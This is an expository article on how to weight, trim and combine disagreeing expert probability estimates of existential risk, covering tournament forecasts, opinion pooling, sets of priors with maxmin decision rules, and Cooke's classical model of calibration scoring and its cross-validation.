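# Performance Weighting and Trimming of Experts in Sets of Priors for Existential Risk

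## From disagreeing experts to a set of probabilities

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Candidates include a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. No such event has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Any estimate has to rely on people's judgements, which differ by factors of a hundred or more.

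A decision-maker can merge the experts' probabilities into a single one, using a rule that statisticians call a pool. Or they can keep a prior set, which is a set of probabilities for the event that they treat as admissible. Either way, some experts may deserve less trust than others. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who have done well on questions with known answers, and trimming leaves out the most extreme estimates. Statisticians developed both methods mainly for pools, where a doubtful expert with a small weight shifts the average only slightly. In a prior set, one estimate can determine the decision, so the choice of which experts to include matters much more.

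### How far apart the estimates are

The fullest evidence on the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in the relevant risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over horizons of up to two years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants deliberated in four stages and were rewarded both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), the institute's research director recalled that the organisers had spent about six months on definitions beforehand. Disagreements between participants were therefore at least about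 the same event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But even for extinction through nuclear war, the experts' median of 0.55% was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

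Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. They remark that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Either way, a decision-maker cannot simply wait for the experts to reach a consensus through discussion.

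The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project that tried harder to resolve disagreement, this time among 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. (Karger, speaking to Rodriguez and Harris, quoted 25% and 0.1%, a factor of 250.) The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring them together, but the best one they found would close only about one percentage point of the gap on average. Because the organisers recruited people who disagreed, the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts at large, but its persistence is more informative. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the groups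 gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader class of AI disasters over the next thousand years.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The same readers cited a companion survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants, but nobody had measured it. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups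 about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't show which group to believe either.

The XPT's forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its standing panel on AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives medians of 5% for an AI catastrophe, with no condition on the speed of progress, and 10% for a catastrophe from any cause. The 10% for any cause is half the 20% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022, but a different group of people answered,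 so opinion may not have shifted. The institute also asked four AI models, whose median was 12.3% for a catastrophe from AI and 19% for one from any cause. Their forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Other recent figures are harder to compare. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median of 5% for an outcome like human extinction, and 10% under one wording of the question. In September 2026 the researchers' odds became a public controversy, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described them as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that those experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a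 catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these estimates don't belong in a set of probabilities for extinction. The probabilities in a prior set must all be for the same event by the same deadline, and much apparent disagreement disappears once people stop mixing events.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard. Two of the estimates, for a pandemic that starts from laboratory research on influenza, differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both use the same toy model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that containment then fails.

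### Merging the estimates

In an invented example, eight experts (the "eight-estimate panel") estimate the probability of some existential catastrophe this century as 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 20% and 50%.

The most familiar pool is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities in which the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the panel's linear pool is its mean, about 10.1%. The two highest estimates account for 87% of that figure. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth estimates, is 2%.

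A geometric pool multiplies probabilities where the linear pool adds them. For an event that either happens or does not, the calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence. The pool converts each estimate p to odds p/(1−p), multiplies the eight odds together, takes the eighth root and converts the result back to a probability. For this panel, the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.4%. Low estimates can lower this figure substantially. If the most optimistic expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, it would fall to 0.8%, while the mean would barely change and the median would not change. If any expert said exactly zero, the geometric pool would be zero, whatever the other seven said.

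Three respectable ways of pooling the same eight numbers give results that differ by a factor of seven. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use axioms to examine which method is right. One condition is that the pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Another is that when the experts all agree, the pool adopts their shared probabilities. With more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools satisfy both conditions. Yet Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible only as a fair way of giving each person a say. If the aim is to make good use of the experts' information, they favour geometric pooling when the experts share their information, and multiplying the probabilities when each expert holds private evidence.

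Their analysis also shows that a linear pool cannot in general weight experts differently for different events, even though it seems sensible to trust a nuclear strategist on war and a virologist on pandemics. Suppose the strategist gives 2% to extinction by war and 1% to extinction by pandemic, the virologist gives 1% and 4%, and the two events exclude each other. If the pool uses the strategist's 2% for war and the virologist's 4% for pandemics, the probability of one or the other should be 6%. But if it weights the experts equally for the combined event, it averages their totals of 3% and 5% and gets 4%, which breaks the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

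### Keeping the estimates apart

A decision-maker who keeps a set of priors does not make this choice of pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each probability is one member's opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the decision-maker believes. Here the members are actual experts, but a single person with mixed evidence could also hold such a set.

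Two numbers summarise the set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the eight-estimate panel, they are 0.01% and 50%. The lower probability that the catastrophe does *not* occur is one minus the upper probability that it does, which is 50%. The lower probabilities of the two outcomes therefore add up to only 50.01%. The remaining 49.99 percentage points are the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, which a single probability cannot express.

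The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a vague state of belief can be the correct response to thin evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes his view that a person may see the evidence perfectly clearly and still refuse to name a number, because the evidence does not support one. This fits existential risk rather well. Nothing known about the panel's subject favors 1.4% over 10.1%, so anyone who reports just one of them is relying on a choice of formula rather than on knowledge.

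Another objection is to averaging itself, which here gives 10.1%, a probability that no expert on the panel believes. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) considers planners who must act for people with conflicting beliefs and who fear that those beliefs are distorted. Its opening example is expert disagreement about AI. Such planners regard a blend of several beliefs as a "statistical artifact" with less support than any of the beliefs in it. Mudekereza proves that, under some further conditions, they never blend beliefs and instead adopt those of one individual. This result also counts against the planners' approach, since a rule that follows one person is hardly a neutral way to treat a panel.

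Sets also have a serious drawback, which is that they record the range of opinion but not how many people hold each view. If seven experts said 1% and the eighth said 50%, the upper probability would be 50%. Asking more experts cannot narrow the set, so a decision-maker who consults a thousand may end up with a range from nearly zero to nearly one. A pooled probability usually becomes more stable as the sample grows.

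### Deciding with a set

A set of probabilities gives each act a range of expected utilities, so a decision-maker needs a rule for comparing ranges. In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the best-known one, the maxmin rule, from axioms about preference. The decision-maker calculates each act's expected utility under every member of the set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Their theorem does not cover how to construct the set from a panel of experts.

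Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would halve that loss but cost 6 units whether or not the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe has probability p, the expected loss is 100p without the precaution and 6 + 50p with it. The precaution lowers the expected loss when 6 + 50p is less than 100p, or when p is greater than 12%.

| Probability used | Loss without precaution | Loss with precaution | Buy? |
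|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.4% | 1.4 | 6.7 | No |
| Median, 2% | 2.0 | 7.0 | No |
| Mean, 10.1% | 10.1 | 11.0 | No |
| Upper probability, 50% | 50.0 | 31.0 | Yes |

Someone who follows the maxmin rule uses the last row. Both expected losses grow with p, so both acts look worst at the highest probability in the set. The person compares the two acts at that point and takes the precaution whenever the upper probability exceeds 12%. The seven lower estimates could all fall to zero without changing the decision. It also doesn't matter whether the set contains only the eight estimates or every value between them as well, because the highest probability is the same in both cases.

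A more reserved rule requires unanimity, so that one act beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every member of the set. Six of the panel's estimates count against the precaution and two count in favour, so the unanimity rule does not rank the options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in decision theory, uses a single set for both rules, calling a choice objectively rational if it passes the unanimity test and subjectively rational if it passes the maxmin test. The maxmin rule always ranks the options, which is an advantage when a decision has a deadline, but for this precaution the most worried expert's estimate determines the choice.

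The lowest probability in the set matters when an act lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose the panel's estimates concern a runaway warming of the planet, and a drastic cooling scheme would cancel the warming completely if it were coming but do 51 units of harm if it were not. The scheme's expected loss is 51(1−p), which is greatest at the lowest probability, 0.01%, where it is about 51 units. Doing nothing is worst at the highest probability, where it loses 50. The maxmin rule therefore rejects the scheme. Removing the four lowest estimates raises the lower probability to 3% and reduces the scheme's worst expected loss to about 49.5. The rule then accepts the scheme, so leaving out optimists can change the decision just as leaving out pessimists can.

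The case for the ordinary precaution depends on two experts. Without the one who said 50%, the upper probability drops to 20%, and the precaution is still the better choice, with a loss of 16 against 20 without it. If the expert who said 20% is also left out, the upper probability drops to 6% and the decision flips, because the loss is 9 with the precaution and 6 without it. Those two experts may have misjudged the danger badly, or they may have noticed something that the other six missed, and a decision-maker cannot tell which from their estimates alone. Which estimates, if any, may a decision-maker drop or discount, and on what evidence?

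## Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

One way to weight experts is by how well they answer questions whose answers can be checked. The best-known method for doing this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology published in 1991. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) reviewed 45 expert panels that had used it, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to office rents. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the known answers support that hypothesis.

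Everyone involved accepts the procedure before seeing its result, so anyone who later dislikes the result has to find a fault in the method rather than just object that the wrong experts scored highest.

The analyst asks the experts two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the decision depends on, and nobody can answer them yet. Seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate what share of Europe's children will be unvaccinated in 2030. For seed questions, the analyst can ask for the same share in 2015 to 2018, if the only report with those figures is due that December.

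For each question, the expert gives three numbers called quantiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of being at or below the 5% quantile, a 50% chance of being at or below the 50% quantile (the median), and a 5% chance of being above the 95% quantile.

### From quantiles to a calibration score

The three quantiles divide the scale into four bins. If the expert's uncertainty is right, the true answers should land in the bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts where they did land. With N seed questions, observed shares s₁ to s₄ and nominal shares p₁ to p₄, the test statistic is

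2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The sum in brackets is the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the nominal ones. It is zero when they match and grows as they diverge, and an empty bin adds nothing to it. If the answers fall into the bins independently and with the nominal probabilities, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution for large N, with three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least as large as the observed value.

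Suppose Ada answers ten seed questions. One true value falls below her 5% quantile, four fall between that and her median, five fall between her median and her 95% quantile, and none falls above that. Her statistic is 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)], or about 1.50, which gives a score of 0.68. Ben answers the same questions, and his counts in those four ranges are three, three, two and two. Half of the true values lie outside his 90% intervals, but he should expect only one in ten to do so. His statistic is 10.62 and his score is 0.014.

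| Expert | Answers in the four bins | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with ten seeds | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ada | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Cleo | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Ben | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

Ada's score is 49 times Ben's. Her score means that if her quantiles were accurate, luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 68% of the time, not that she has a 68% chance of being right. Nobody can score 1 with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half an answer to fall in each 5% tail. Excessive caution also lowers the score. An expert whose intervals were wide enough to catch all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55.

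Cleo's bin counts come from an example of Hanea and Nane's. She gave the same intervals as an expert with the best possible score and differed only in four medians, which happened to equal the true values exactly. Because a value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, these four perfect guesses cut her score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences of that size, and add that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with ten seeds. That advice is sensible, but the model makes weight proportional to the score, so Cleo gets less than half the other expert's weight.

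The usual ten seed questions can therefore only distinguish very good performance from very bad. Cooke (2022) makes the same point in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, but defends ten as a compromise, because experts have limited patience and their performance usually differs widely within a panel. Ben performed badly enough for ten questions to reveal it.

But the p-value also assumes that the seeds are independent, and often they are not. They may concern the same indicator in several countries or in successive years. If a recession then pushes all the answers the same way, that single surprise makes an expert with sensible uncertainty look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026) simulated panels of well-calibrated experts facing correlated seeds in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. About 5% of the experts should have scored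 below 0.05. In one of the more strongly correlated settings, 26% did so with 30 seeds and 62% with 100, so asking more questions of the same kind made the error worse.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula with the effective number of seeds, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three studies on political violence, conflict and the economy, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. At that rate, Ada and Ben's ten seeds count as about six. Ada's score rises to 0.83 and Ben's to 0.095, so the ratio between them falls from 49 to about 9, and Ben now passes the conventional 0.05 threshold. When the answers are all higher than an expert's medians, the expert may be biased, or one common surprise may have raised all the answers. Even with the correction, a single set of answers cannot fully distinguish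 these explanations, and more data of the same sort would not remove this limit.

### Why information counts for less

An expert could be well calibrated and useless, by giving very wide intervals every time. The model therefore has a second score, for information, which measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one. For each seed the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin, and computes

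0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the range that the four bins take up. The information score is the average of this figure over the seeds. The true values affect it only by helping to set the range. If the estimates span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually work on a logarithmic scale.

On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 have an information score of 0.55. Halving the width of the interval, to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.15. Suppose Ada's answers are all like the wide interval and Ben's are all like the narrow one. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, which is 0.68 × 0.55, or about 0.38, for Ada and 0.014 × 1.15, or about 0.016, for Ben. Ada therefore gets 96% of the weight and Ben gets 4%. If they were equally informative,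 the split would be 98% to 2%.

Cooke and Goossens call information a "slow" function and calibration a "fast" one. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. This difference is deliberate, because it stops overconfident experts from gaining influence by giving narrow intervals. To match Ada's weight through information alone, Ben would have to make his intervals about five trillion times narrower than hers, which would surely lower his already poor calibration score even further.

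In a variant called item weights, the analyst uses an expert's information score for each question instead of the average. Experts who feel less sure about one question than about the others can then reduce their influence on it by giving a wider interval.

### Choosing the cut-off

The model also has a cut-off, a minimum calibration score below which an expert gets no weight. The analyst scales the remaining weights and uses them in a linear pool of the experts' distributions. Researchers confusingly call this pool "the decision maker".

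Cooke describes three ways to set the cut-off. The analyst can fix it in advance, typically at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert keeps some weight. The third way, the optimised cut-off, treats the pool as one more expert. The analyst uses the pool's quantiles for the seed questions to score its calibration and information, and picks the cut-off that maximises the product of the two scores.

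With three experts, there are only three pools to try. A cut-off of 0.014 keeps Ada, Cleo and Ben, 0.39 drops Ben, and 0.68 leaves only Ada. Which pool scores best depends on where the quantiles lie as well as on the bin counts, so it can't be determined from the table above. Cooke reports that the optimised cut-off typically gives weight to only one or two experts, and in 15 of the 45 panels he and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all of it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that scoring the pool with the model's own formula, on the same seeds that were used to set the weights, may favour the method.

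The cut-off can remove experts only in order of calibration, starting with the lowest. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of commercial rents with five experts and 16 seeds, in which one portfolio manager, with a calibration score of 0.33, received all the weight. A pool of that manager and a colleague who had scored 0.02 would have done better. But a third manager had scored 0.15, and the rule does not allow an analyst to exclude that manager while including the one who scored 0.02. Allowing any combination of weights would raise the pool's score further, but it would give experts influence that had little to do with their own performance.

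A zero weight also doesn't mean that an expert performed badly. Cooke says that such experts are not "rejected", and that a smaller group has already captured what they contributed. They still help to set the range for each question. In a study of future sea-level rise that Hanea and Nane re-examine, one expert had no weight in the optimised pool, yet removing that person from the panel lowered the pool's calibration from 0.7 to 0.3. The optimised pool isn't always the best one available. In a defence study with 13 seeds, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, 0.928. The cut-off could not separate them, and the pool of all three did worse than each of them alone.

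### Honesty and quality

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. The classical model's weights are "asymptotically" strictly proper, meaning that the property holds in the limit of very many seed questions. Cooke and Goossens illustrate this with an expert who has given honest quantiles for many quantities, then learns how the weights work and is allowed to revise them. This expert would have no reason to change any of the quantiles. The proof assumes that the expert regards the answers to the questions as independent. It also requires a cut-off above zero, because information scores have no upper limit and an expert might otherwise try to make up for very poor calibration with extremely narrow intervals.

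With ten seed questions, the guarantee is only approximate. Calleo notes that critics such as Robert Clemen have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Cooke acknowledges that the guarantee also no longer applies if the analyst decides to keep every expert after seeing the results.

Other scores are strictly proper for each single question, without needing a limit. The most popular is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that such scores encourage honesty but don't measure quality. An expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model avoids this by scoring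 the whole set of answers together.

Their other example is less convincing. Two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, divided into ten groups of 100 with forecasts of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, the frequency of rain exactly matches the forecast in every group. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in each group with a forecast below 50% and on 99% in each group above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34. Nane and Cooke regard this as a fault in the Brier score, and Cooke, discussing the same pair, pities anyone who relies on the second forecaster.

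Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. They would carry it on 500 days with either forecaster, but they would be without it in the rain on 125 days if they followed the first and on 5 if they followed the second. Whatever threshold they choose, they would never be worse off following the second forecaster. The classical model would nevertheless give nearly all the weight to the first. Calibration measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies, and a poorly calibrated expert can still be very good at telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

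### When the answer is yes or no

Quantiles suit quantities such as rents or infection rates. Extinction either happens or does not, so an expert gives it a single probability, and there are no quantiles to sort answers into. Cooke's model has a version for such events, but it needs much more data, and the standard software does not include it. All 45 panels in the 2008 review used quantiles.

Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, set out how it works. The expert assigns each seed event to one of ten probability bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Each bin has a nominal probability at its midpoint, so 5% for the lowest. For a bin that holds n events, the analyst compares the share that happened, s, with the nominal probability p, and computes

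2n × [s ln(s/p) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−p))]

The analyst adds up the results for all ten bins. The calibration score is again a p-value, this time from a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

The approximation needs a fair number of events in every bin. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that n × p and n × (1−p) should both be at least 4. By this rule, the lowest bin needs 80 events and the ten bins together need 288. In the four-year geopolitical forecasting project whose data Hanea and Nane used, none of the 150 participants answered more than 96 questions.

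For existential risk, the width of the bins is an even bigger obstacle. Six of the estimates in the eight-estimate panel, from 0.01% to 6%, fall in the lowest bin, where the model treats them all as 5%. Suppose the seeds are ten possible disasters and none happens. An expert who gave each a 0.01% chance and another who gave each a 9% chance would both have a statistic of 1.03 and a calibration score above 0.99. Narrower bins could in principle separate the two experts, but by the same rule of thumb, a bin centred on 0.1% needs 4,000 events and one centred on 0.01% needs 40,000.

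Hanea and Nane tried to reduce the number of questions needed by using a score that requires no approximation. It counts how many of the seed events happened and compares the total with the exact distribution implied by the expert's bins. The score was unstable in their tests, and a deeper flaw is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. An expert who puts ten events in the lowest bin and ten in the highest would get a perfect score even if all of the first ten happened and none of the second ten did, because the total would still be the ten that the bins predict.

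The classical model offers no support for scoring experts on their quantiles for quantities like next year's deaths from an infectious disease, then applying the resulting weights to their probabilities of extinction. Hanea and Nane say in their guide to the model that seed and target questions should have exactly the same format, because nothing suggests that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies that found a negative relationship between how well experts judged single quantities and how well they judged the dependence between quantities.

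### From a pool to a set

Even if an analyst has calibration scores that everyone trusts, the classical model produces one probability distribution for each target, not a set. Suppose Ada puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, Ben puts it at 50%, and they are equally informative. Their weights of 98% and 2% then give a pooled probability of about 2%. Someone considering the precaution from the earlier example, which is worth taking only if the probability is above 12%, would decline it.

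In a prior set the weights have no such effect. Under the maxmin rule, Ben's 50% determines the recommendation as long as he is a member, however low his calibration score. If a cut-off excludes him, the recommendation reverses. The cut-off is the only part of the model that acts like a membership rule for the set.

The optimised cut-off is a poor way to choose which experts to trim from a set of priors. It drops experts whose answers to the seed questions add little to the pool, and some of them may be well calibrated. Dropping them hardly affects the pool's performance, but if one of them gave the highest estimate of the target, it lowers the set's upper probability for reasons unrelated to competence.

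A fixed threshold such as 0.05 at least tests each expert separately, but its strictness depends on the number of seeds. Cleo passes easily with ten. If she answered 30 seeds and the true values fell into her bins in the same proportions, her score would be 0.03 and she would be excluded, although her judgement would be no worse. The threshold also excludes many experts. Hanea and Nane plot the scores of 322 experts from Delft's studies before 2006, and 73% are below 0.05. If the members of the eight-estimate panel did no better, only two of the eight estimates would remain in the set.

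## Do performance weights predict better than equal weights?

A cut-off that removes three quarters of a panel is defensible only if experts' scores on seed questions predict how well they answer other questions. Researchers usually check this by comparing two linear pools of the same experts' distributions, one using the classical model's performance weights and the other using equal weights. Equal weights are a natural benchmark because they require no seed questions and no justification.

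The evidence comes from panels that public bodies, companies and foundations commissioned for practical purposes. The Delft database covers 45 panels up to 2006, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seeds each. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 panels from 2006 to early 2015, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each and were generally better funded and documented. Those 33 panels had 320 experts in total, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, which extends the collection to 49 panels and 516 experts. Only 133 of the 516 passed the usual 0.05 threshold for calibration, but most panels had one or two who did. Performance weighting ought to help in such panels, because equal weighting dilutes a few good experts with many poor ones.

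Performance weights earned a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, when tested on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Typically, the performance-weighted pool scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight pool, and the best single expert scored 1.8 times as high as the equal-weight pool. But the optimised cut-off nearly guarantees a good result on these questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

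### Holding back some of the seeds

Researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions soon enough to compare the pools on them, so they use cross-validation. They set the weights with some of the seed questions, called the training set, and compare the pools on the rest, called the test set.

Colson and Cooke put 80% of the seeds in the training set, so with ten seeds there are 45 possible training sets of eight. For each one, they calculated the weights and the optimised cut-off from the eight seeds, then scored both pools on the other two. They averaged each pool's combined score over all 45 training sets and divided the performance-weighted pool's average by the equal-weight pool's, so a ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

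The ratio was above 1 in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two pools were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 42 of 49 panels, which has a probability of less than one in five million on the same assumption. Those 49 panels include the first 33, so the evidence overlaps. The typical ratio was 1.44 in the smaller collection and 1.63 in the larger, well below the 3.4 on the original seeds. Individual panels ranged from 0.44 for a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 for one on errors by flight crews. Performance weights helped most when the panel's best expert was very well calibrated.

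The gain came from information rather than calibration. In the 49 panels, the performance-weighted pool had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the test seeds, against 0.54 for equal weights. But its distributions were much more concentrated, about twice as informative in Colson and Cooke's panels, and the combined score multiplies calibration by information. Someone planning a repair budget might accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for much narrower intervals, but there is less reason to accept it when a decision about a catastrophe relies on the upper end of the range.

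Two test seeds are also too few to measure calibration well. When both true values fall inside a pool's 90% intervals, the model's formula gives the pool 0.94 if one value is above the pool's median and the other below, but 0.36 if both are on the same side. Even for a perfect forecaster, which of these happens is luck. A perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.56 on two seeds, while an unbiased pool with intervals so wide that they never miss would average 0.65. A test this small therefore favours overly wide intervals, which may account for some of the equal-weight pool's lead in calibration.

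### How much the split matters

Researchers have divided the seeds in several other ways, with less uniform results. The panels in these tests overlap.

| Test | Panels | Seeds held back | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke (2008) | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible number | 45 of 62 panels |
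| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 of 49 panels |

Clemen's 9 out of 14 could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, confirmed half of Clemen's figures but suspected that leaving out one seed at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, explains why with a coin example. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight and the pool gives heads a probability of 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this pool on the omitted tail, to which it gives only 32%. If the analyst leaves out a head instead,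 the pool gives that head only 32%. Each omission shifts weight towards the expert who did badly on the omitted toss, and over all ten tosses the pool's likelihood falls to about a hundredth of what it would have been with equal weights.

The objection is sound. Still, two follow-up studies by other researchers, Lin and Cheng, also left out one seed at a time. The first found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels, but the second found no significant advantage in 40. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the published ones, and that only the code from Eggstaff's project, which Colson and Cooke corrected and reused, exactly matches the standard software. Most of the favourable results therefore come from Cooke and a few collaborators.

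The result also depends on the choice of 80%. In 2013, Cooke recommended training sets of less than half the seeds and test sets of at least eight, preferably nine. Colson and Cooke instead used most of the seeds for training, because weights based on a few seeds are erratic and unlike those an analyst would use in practice. This is reasonable, but with training sets of 20% to 40%, performance weights did better than equal weights in only 19 or 20 of the 33 panels, too few to rule out chance. This would be expected if two to four seeds are too few to identify the good experts, in which case the method's advantage depends on having enough seeds.

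Weights may be unstable even when they are based on 80% of the seeds. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gives 560 possible training sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one training set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general and not the particular pool it produces. This instability is a problem for a pool and a worse one for a prior set, because which experts are included could depend on which three seeds the analyst left out.

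Cross-validation also cannot show that experts' skill carries over to a different kind of question, because the held-back seed questions come from the same list as the training questions and often concern the same period and the same sort of quantity.

### Are some experts really better?

People who weight experts equally may believe that the differences in their scores are noise, caused by a bad day or an unlucky choice of seeds. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they randomly reassign the panel's answers to each seed, one to each imaginary expert, and repeat this a thousand times for each panel. The test doesn't require building any pools. If the differences are noise, the real panel should look like one of the shuffled ones.

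In the earlier example, Ada's calibration score was 0.68 and Ben's was 0.014. If the test's shuffle mixed their answers evenly, each would score about 0.31, so the panel's best score would fall by more than half. When a real panel's best or average score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the same people must have repeatedly given good answers.

Real differences between experts seem to be common but not universal. In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Cooke and colleagues estimate that rejecting the random expert hypothesis for every panel would be wrong in about 11 of them.

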